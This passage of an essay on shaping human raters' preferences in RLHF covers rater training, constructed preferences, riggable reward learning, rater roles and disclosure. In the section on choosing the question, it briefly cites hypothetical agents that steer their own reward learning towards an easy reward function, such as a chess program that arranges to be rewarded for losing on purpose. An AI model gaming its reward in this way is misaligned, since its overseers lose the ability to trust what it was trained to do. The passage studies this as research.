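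### Why the delivery experiments leave this open

Everyone in a delivery experiment learned the same reward function, so conformity alone is a poor test of whether answers depend on the rater's values. If the researchers had taught everyone to value safety and then told one group to pick the safe path, that group's answers would have matched the taught values perfectly, even though the instruction had made those values irrelevant. The researchers could have detected this only if some raters had learned to value speed instead.

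The rule taught in the lessons, "Choose the path with the higher score so far", doesn't favour any particular path, and raters need to know the rewards to apply it. In the space task, raters who had learned this partial-return rule with the delivery van applied it to a new set of rewards, which is some evidence that their answers depended on the rewards. The display experiment is weaker evidence, because a rater who had forgotten every reward could still have answered using the number on the screen.

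A direct test would keep the map and the pairs the same and vary the rewards. Researchers could teach half the raters that brick carries an extra penalty and the other half that it doesn't, give everyone the same training, and check whether the two halves disagree on the pairs where their rewards imply different preferences.

The delivery van experiment could not test whether training changes people's existing values, because nobody has a long-held view of what a coin is worth to a delivery van. A test would need to use something people already care about, such as how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a dangerous road. Researchers could measure this through real choices before and after the training, and compare the change with that in an untrained group.

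### Did raters accept the rule?

The experiments come closest to the raters' own opinions in the closing survey, where trained raters agreed more with the regret rule than with the partial-return rule. These are their average ratings out of 7:

| Task on which raters gave preferences | Partial-return rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Space, after the delivery lesson | 4.8 | 6.6 |

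Each group had only ten people, but the gap in the delivery task is almost four times its standard error, and the gap in the space task was also statistically significant. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain the difference, because both groups had the same reason to be polite. The goal of the game might explain it, since raters had learned that the van should make as much money as possible, and the "biggest possible final score" serves that goal better than the score so far. The ratings may therefore show that regret suits the game without showing that people judge by regret elsewhere.

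Raters who had learned partial return were close to the middle of the scale, yet about three quarters of their answers in the delivery task followed the rule. Some of them were presumably reporting which path the rule favoured rather than the one they would have chosen themselves. Their labels can still be good evidence about rewards if the learner interprets them as partial-return labels, just as someone who wants the more expensive of two coats can still say truthfully which is cheaper. It would be a mistake to reuse the labels later as a record of which path each person preferred, so developers should store them with the question raters were asked and the training they received.

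### Preferences that people form while answering

The defence so far depends on raters having a reward function before anyone asks them about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are themselves cautious about this, writing that human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

Psychologists have made similar arguments for decades. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) relies largely on preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. For example, a person may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the large one. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if the ranking depends on the method. The opposing view is that people have fairly well-defined opinions and that careful questioning is a neutral way to find them out. *Knowing What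 You Want* (2011) calls this view an "article of faith" among researchers.

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) takes a middle position, arguing that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and so have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. This fits the defence quite well. In the delivery task, the rewards correspond to the basic values. A rater who compares two unfamiliar paths has to work out a preference from those rewards, and training changes only how the rater does this.

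Raters of chatbot answers may not have settled how to weigh their values against each other. Someone can care about both honesty and kindness without ever having decided how blunt an honest answer may be. If a guideline sets that limit, it supplies one of the weights that the learner is supposed to infer, and the label then reflects both the rater's values and the guideline.

Simon et al. (2008) repeat a suggestion from earlier work that preferences are more like something an architect builds than something an archaeologist digs up. One work they credit, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Valuing Environmental Resources*, discusses surveys that put a money value on things like wetlands and clean groundwater. If people build their preferences when asked, there is no existing preference to damage, but they can still build one badly. This seems to happen when someone forms a preference after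 hearing about only one side of a trade-off.

### Answers with little or nothing behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF data. They distinguish a constructed preference, which a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, from a non-attitude, an answer with no real preference behind it. Only the constructed preference carries any information about the person's values.

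In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on how the researchers interpreted each exchange.

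Wording also affected the ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the same people rated pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

The researchers' headline figure, the 18.6% of majority harm labels that reversed when they filtered out inconsistent raters, came from three steps:

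1. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings.
2. They split the raters at the median of this measure.
3. They repeatedly drew simulated panels of five from all raters and from each half, and checked whether the majority rated a prompt above 50.

Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of the more consistent raters changed the labels of 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters changed 11. These counts are hard to match to the headline figure of 18.6%, which could be 17 of about 91 prompts or 28 of about 150. If the headline figure combines the two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

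The measure of inconsistency can also flag sensible ratings. A rater who gives 5 to a request for help protecting a password and 95 to a request for help stealing one will vary a lot within the privacy theme. Dropping such people favours those who judge by topic instead of by detail. The more consistent raters also rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering makes the standard stricter. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters can change the labels, but much weaker evidence that the excluded people had no preferences to measure.

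For a developer, the exact percentage matters less than whether the rater has values that bear on the question. Training can make answers more informative when a rater has relevant values but applies them erratically. But if the rater has no preference about a greeting, a rule such as "prefer the warmer reply" will produce consistent labels that reflect the developer's preference instead of the rater's.

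### When revising a choice corrects a mistake

Does shaping distort a value or help the rater form one? Decision theorists have argued about a similar question since 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais presented hypothetical gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage. In the version Savage later published, a lottery has 100 tickets and a person makes two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

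| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred A to B, and D to C. This broke his own sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that is the same for both options should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. After laying out the tickets this way, Savage switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

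This looks a lot like shaping, since a new display and a rule led to an answer that fitted the model. It also seems to meet both conditions. Savage didn't say that he had come to value money differently. He could have satisfied the principle by choosing either A and C or B and D, so he still had to consult his own taste. Telling him to choose C would have produced the same answer without revealing anything about that taste.

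Savage was more likely than most people to accept the principle, because he had proposed it. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's problem to 29 other people. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read an argument for Allais's position. When they chose again, the most common pattern of choices still broke the principle.

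A later repeat with 147 people and real payments produced a similar result. Sixty people broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many had switched. Of the original 60, 32 now followed the principle, while 33 of the other 87 now broke it. If the researchers had presented only Savage's argument, they might have seen violations fall by about half and concluded that people were correcting mistakes. The lessons in the delivery experiments were one-sided, because each group heard the case for only one rule.

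Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided persuasion by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. One of the six rules was transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C). A selected rule could then be used to make a choice for that person. People selected the rules about 85% of the time. They selected deliberately unappealing opposites, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

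The 224 laboratory participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study selected rules, then chose between lotteries, and often broke rules they had selected. When the researchers showed them these conflicts, they changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left just over a third of the conflicts as they were. For the rule closest to Savage's principle, they changed their choices in 34% of cases and gave up the rule in 16%.

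People sometimes treat their own choices as mistakes, particularly when they have accepted the rule beforehand. Judging by the agreement ratings, the case that training corrects such mistakes is stronger for regret than for partial return. Someone who accepts regret as a standard but plans routes badly may well see training as help. With partial return, it is more honest to say that raters are reporting a quantity the learner needs, without claiming that the training improves their judgment.

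### Choosing the result by choosing the question

If people form some preferences while answering, whoever chooses the question may influence what the learner concludes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) provide useful terms for this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, although they study a different case, in which an agent learns its reward function while already trying to earn reward. Such an agent can gain by steering the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

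In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | Nothing, since either parent would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
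| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the answer, but the child can't predict how | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it can *expect* to learn. In the child's case, this means

$$E[R \mid \text{ask mother}] = E[R \mid \text{ask father}]$$

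In the middle row, both sides are half banker and half doctor. In the last row, they differ, and a child who wants a high reward will ask the mother. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard, because facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover it.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip and normally earns its reward when its own side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will do this because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

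In shaping, two questions play the role of the parents. A rater who is torn between speed and safety might answer "safe" when the question mentions accidents but "fast" when it mentions delays. A designer who knows this can choose the reward function by choosing the question. If the designer doesn't know how each question affects the answer, they can't aim for a particular result, but the wording will still influence it.

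The comparison is limited because a designer doesn't automatically gain from an easy reward function, as the agent does, although a delivery company might well gain from one that favours speed. Different answers also don't prove that anyone has rigged the learning. In the coin example, partial return and regret led to opposite choices from the same rewards, and a learner that knows which rule each rater used can infer the same rewards from both answers. Influence is a problem when the learned reward functions differ, so comparing labels alone can't reveal it.

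Designers can reduce the risk by finalizing the question and the training before they see which reward function results. This stops them from picking the version with the most convenient outcome, but it doesn't make the question neutral.

### Testing whether the evidence survived

A developer could start by checking whether datasets shaped towards different models lead to the same reward function. One group of raters would learn to judge by partial return and another by regret, and the learner would fit each group's labels with the matching model. It's better to compare the optimal behaviour under each reward function than the reward values, since partial-return labels often can't determine a constant added to the rewards.

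The two groups' reward functions will differ somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, the developer can split each group's raters in half at random and learn a separate reward function from each half. If the two groups differ more than the halves do, something other than shared values has affected the answers. Raters may simply have followed one rule badly, so it would help to run the comparison first on a task where raters are taught the rewards and the right answer is known. Matching reward functions would be some evidence that the answers reflect the raters' values, but not proof, because both lessons might have the same slant, such as covering money and never safety.

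Asking the raters again later is also worthwhile. As a cheap routine check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but this gives only a rough score for one person. If a rater's answers match their earlier ones on 80% of 20 items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. For research-grade checks, they recommend repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks.

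To check whether training changed raters' values, a developer should put an ordinary question to trained and untrained raters some weeks later. Repeating the trained question is not enough, because a rater who remembers the rule will give the trained answer whatever they value. If the two groups answer the ordinary question alike, and there are enough people to detect a difference, the training probably changed only how raters expressed their values. A lasting difference is harder to interpret. The trained raters may have formed a considered view, or they may have kept a habit, like the people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments who went on rejecting unfair offers after they had stopped training an AI. Their choices outside the task, such as which route they take when their own time is at stake, could help distinguish the two.

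Finally, developers can ask raters whether they endorse their shaped answers. They could show raters the pairs where their trained and ordinary answers differ, with an argument for each side. Raters could then keep either answer, reject the rule or leave the conflict unresolved. The list of possible rules should include an obviously bad one, such as "choose the path with more turns", to catch people who accept any rule. Judging by the lottery experiment, quite a few raters will leave the conflict unresolved. Developers should record those conflicts, because forcing a single label would hide the fact that the rater hasn't settled on a preference.

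## Who may decide how raters should judge

A rater can understand a developer's rule, apply it correctly and still think it is bad. The developer then has to decide whether to keep the rater's own answer, correct it or stop hiring the rater. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on what the developer wants raters for, which accounts of RLHF rarely state.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles:

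- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer can simply overrule the rater.
- **Evidence:** raters tell the designers something they don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore it are being irrational.
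- **Authority:** raters decide on the public's behalf. The designers then have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is wrong.

A lone crowdworker has no authority over a company. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could gain that authority if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to give it to them.

Common ways of managing raters suit some of these roles and defeat others:

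| Role | Training raters in the designers' view | Gold labels | Removing raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Proper | Proper | Proper |
| Evidence about facts | Self-defeating, though teaching relevant skills is fine | Proper if someone can verify the answers independently | Proper for proven errors only |
| Evidence about a community's views | Self-defeating | Self-defeating | Self-defeating |
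| Authority | Self-defeating | Self-defeating | Self-defeating |

(The row on facts goes a little beyond Coyne, who treats gold labels written by designers as a sign of extension.)

The role also affects how a developer should combine answers. If 60% of a representative panel find a joke offensive, that percentage is the finding about the community, and a majority label of "offensive" omits the 40% who did not. For a factual question, a majority vote makes more sense because disagreement is probably due to error.

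Teaching raters *how to report* a preference is different from teaching them what to prefer. A pollster can explain how to fill in a ranking without telling people what to put first. The delivery lessons were meant to teach only how to report, so they could be compatible with any of the roles. Excluding people who chose a collision with a sheep was also reasonable, because everyone had learned that a collision loses 50 points. But in a survey of what people value, a similar rule would exclude anyone with an unusual opinion.

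Some roles can be combined, as when a jury's verdict counts both as evidence of what happened and as a decision others must respect. But a developer can't treat raters as independent representatives of the public if it selects them for agreeing with the company.

### Misattribution

Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a pipeline work against each other. Suppose 40% of the public want a chatbot to answer a certain political question and 60% want it to refuse. The designers favour answering and screen raters with gold labels that reflect this. If 90% of the people who share the designers' view pass, but only 30% of the others do, the share of raters who favour answering becomes

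$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 67\%$$

The screening has turned a minority view into a two-thirds majority. This does no harm if the company only wants raters to apply its policy, but it makes the ratings useless for learning what the public thinks.

A related failure is fragmentation, in which vague instructions leave each rater to guess whose standard to apply.

The most serious failure is misattribution, in which a company publicly misdescribes how it used its raters. In the example, the company might announce that two thirds of its raters wanted the chatbot to answer, and that the chatbot therefore reflects people's values. It would be presenting its own opinion as theirs. If the chatbot then caused harm, the company could also claim to have deferred to the public, although it had made the decision itself. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term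 from earlier work on how organisations use technology to shed responsibility.

Extension isn't misattribution if the company admits to it, as OpenAI did in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT.

Coyne thinks raters should have different roles for different questions. A company has a legitimate interest in its chatbot's tone, so extension is appropriate there. Judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about the community, and judging whether a dose is correct requires evidence about facts. Coyne favours giving authority to representatives of the public on politically controversial questions. Developers would therefore need separate pipelines, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each one gets. Coyne replies that this decision needs a role too, which is consistent but doesn't settle who should make the decision.

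### A consultation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that seems at first to give the public authority. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each prompt by their own preference and explaining their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time.

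A researcher and an automated process each turned disagreements into proposed changes to the document. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also warned that public input was less likely to change higher-ranking rules.

Under Coyne's classification, this gave OpenAI evidence about people's views but gave participants no authority, because the company could decline any proposal. Asking people for their own preferences is a suitable way to gather such evidence. The sample is less suitable, since participants had to read English and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, although a survey of public opinion should also find where people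 disagree.

The company had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Participants judged one prompt at a time, so they weren't asked to consider whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. But a decision made for that reason reflects the company's judgment rather than the participants'.

OpenAI openly lists legitimacy among its concerns and acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the larger claim that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped. People whose advice a company can decline aren't in control of the result, so this is a mild misattribution. The claim would be more accurate if OpenAI had chosen a representative panel and promised in advance to follow its majority on a defined set of questions.

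### Survey research and content moderation

D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF in general is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Like survey researchers, developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments. Those judgments then determine what a system may produce, as in content moderation.

Surveys and moderation require opposite treatment of the people who answer, just as descriptive and prescriptive labelling do. Some lessons in how to judge would spoil a survey but may be basic training for a moderator.

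D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF falls short of established survey standards in four areas. The examples in the table are illustrations:

| Standard | What a survey researcher has to establish | How RLHF can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | That the answers measure the intended quality | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive |
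| Population definition | Whose views the answers represent | A company uses whichever workers a labelling platform supplies |
| Aggregation | How separate answers become one result | A majority label hides a split of 55% to 45% |
| Interpretation | What the answers justify concluding | A company treats labels produced under its own guidelines as public opinion |

Repeating questions won't reveal the first problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. A developer can discover the difference by asking raters in interviews how they understood the word, and can then fix it by defining the word. This improves the survey without telling raters which response to prefer.

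When RLHF is used to moderate content, its rules are buried in the system and hard to scrutinise. When a social media company deletes a post, it can name the rule, and the user can dispute it. If a chatbot has learned to avoid an answer, the user cannot find out which instruction to raters was responsible.

### What developers should disclose

D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore call for much more transparency, especially about how developers select and instruct raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already proposed auditing and disclosure standards.

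Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, ask for the labelling instructions, screenshots of the interface and the procedure for selecting labelers. They also raise the possibility of publishing labelers' demographics. They cite an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task, in which the share labelled as offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% and the share labelled as hate speech from 27% to 34%. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell how much the design had affected them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference datasets typically include the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not how long the rater had been working or what they had seen before.

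For shaped preferences, a developer should also publish the target model, the lesson given to raters, any numbers shown on their screens, and how many raters it removed and why. Labels from a randomly chosen group of raters who did not receive the intervention would let others measure its effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this standard because they released their interfaces, code and preference data.

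Disclosure makes misattribution easier to catch. It doesn't make a slanted lesson fair, because a company can publish a slanted lesson in full.

### Calibration or manipulation

One way to steer raters is to show them how an agent behaves before they judge it. Dandekar and colleagues propose a test for when this is manipulation: the developer is calibrating raters' beliefs if the examples represent what the agent really does, but manipulating them if the examples are picked to push the labels in a preferred direction, for instance by hiding failures.

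Their priming study would fail this test if it were used to collect real labels. Some participants saw the car drive well and others saw it crash, so at most one of the videos could have been typical of the car. That was appropriate for testing whether beliefs matter, but it shows that the same screen can easily serve either purpose.

Even a randomly drawn sample can mislead by chance. If a car falls off the cliff road in 7% of drives, the probability that ten random drives include no fall is $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. If each rater saw a different sample, nearly half of them would see no falls, which is another reason to state the failure rate as well.

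The test is harder to apply to the other interventions:

| What raters see | The fact it should represent | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| True return or regret in the delivery task | The score under the rewards they learned | Calibration |
| The outcome of a purchase | What happened to the buyer | Calibration if true, but the test doesn't settle which outcomes to show |
| A learner's estimate of return | What the rater values | Nothing to check it against except the rater's own judgment |
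| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | None | No answer |
| "Put helpfulness before harmlessness" | The company's policy, if presented as policy | Calibration about the policy, no answer about whether it is right |

Choosing which facts to show is a problem because there is no population of facts to sample randomly from. A developer could describe the cliff road by its fall rate or by the minutes it saves. Both descriptions would be true, but they would favour different answers.

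The effect of a guideline depends on the rater's role. Under extension, raters are meant to represent what the designers think, and an accurate guideline calibrates them to it. In a survey of people's own values, the same guideline has no such fact to describe, so it only prescribes answers.

When there is no fact to represent, a developer can ask whether the steering would still work if raters knew its purpose, and whether raters could answer differently without a penalty. By these two tests, the delivery lessons were more respectful than the reworded questions, although the lessons influenced people more. Trained raters knew which rule to apply and could report afterwards that they disagreed with it. Raters who saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had no reason to suspect that other groups were answering a different question.

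### The case for steering

The way a question is presented affects how people answer it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Every question needs some wording and layout, so a developer who refuses to steer raters, and doesn't choose these deliberately, still influences their answers but doesn't know how.

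Unsteered answers can also misrepresent the people who give them. In the coin example, the learner wrongly inferred that the rater disliked coins. Teaching raters what the learner will infer from each answer protects them from being misunderstood in this way.

Raters often seem to welcome the help. Participants in the robot-arm study found comparisons with explanations easier, and people who learned the regret rule mostly agreed with it. Another argument, which Coyne makes, is that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, so a company that openly trains its raters can't blame them for the result.

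### The case against steering

All questions influence people, but that doesn't make every influence acceptable. The effects of wording can be accidental, whereas a lesson in how to judge pushes people in a direction chosen by a company that has a commercial interest in the outcome, or that simply wants an algorithm that costs less to run.

Steering also has the most effect where people have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that how developers ask for preferences also affects the institutions that adopt a system. Schools, hospitals and governments could therefore pass on a lesson's slant to people who never saw the lesson.

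People can also welcome an explanation without endorsing its effect. A question can feel easier because someone else has already made the hard part of the decision. The evidence that people approve is uneven too, since they were lukewarm about the partial-return rule.

Defenders of steering can reply that accidental influences don't cancel out either, because raters usually all see the same wording. They can also limit themselves to lessons about how to report a preference, publish those lessons and keep an unsteered group for comparison. Opponents would point out that nobody has shown that such lessons leave people's values unchanged. Teaching raters how to report a preference is easy to separate from teaching them what to value when a coin is worth one point, but much harder when they have to weigh honesty against kindness.

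This last reply seems right for conflicts between values but much weaker for tasks like the delivery game. If a company wants raters to rank honesty above kindness, it should write that down as its own policy and take responsibility for it. But if raters already know what they want and the learner would misread their answers, leaving them untrained doesn't help them.

### Consent and the freedom to disagree

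Raters can't object to steering they don't know about. Much of the discussion of consent in data labelling is instead about distressing material. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a composite case in which a worker on a mental-health project reads graphic references to self-harm and can't sleep for days. The worker writes that they would never have accepted the task had they been warned. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) address how to design such warnings.

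Steering is unlikely to injure raters in this way, but it can turn their answers into support for a view they reject. To consent to that, raters need to know what their labels will train, whose judgment the developer wants, whether the instructions favour a particular rule, and what happens to people who disagree.

Research ethics offers only partial protection. Dandekar and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board before they showed people videos of a car driving well or crashing. Eckman and colleagues note that labelers are usually doing a task, not being studied, and that regulation lags behind practice. A company could therefore show the same videos to thousands of raters as routine training, perhaps without needing a review.

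Financial pressure also weakens consent. Eckman and colleagues report that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and have no job security. A rater who might lose work for failing a gold-label test has a good reason not to say they disagree with it.

Sometimes a full explanation would change raters' answers, as happened when people learned that they were training an AI. In those cases, a developer could tell raters beforehand that it is withholding some details, explain everything afterwards and let them withdraw their labels.

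A company can let raters disagree with its policy and still keep the policy. The interface could include a box next to each comparison marked "I would have chosen the other one", and ticking it wouldn't affect the rater's pay. A rater whose instructions put helpfulness first could then choose a detailed answer about a dangerous subject and record that they would have preferred a refusal. The company could still train on the label, but could no longer describe it as the rater's own view. If 35% of raters ticked the box for one kind of request, the company would learn that many raters disagreed with its rule, even if all of them had followed it.
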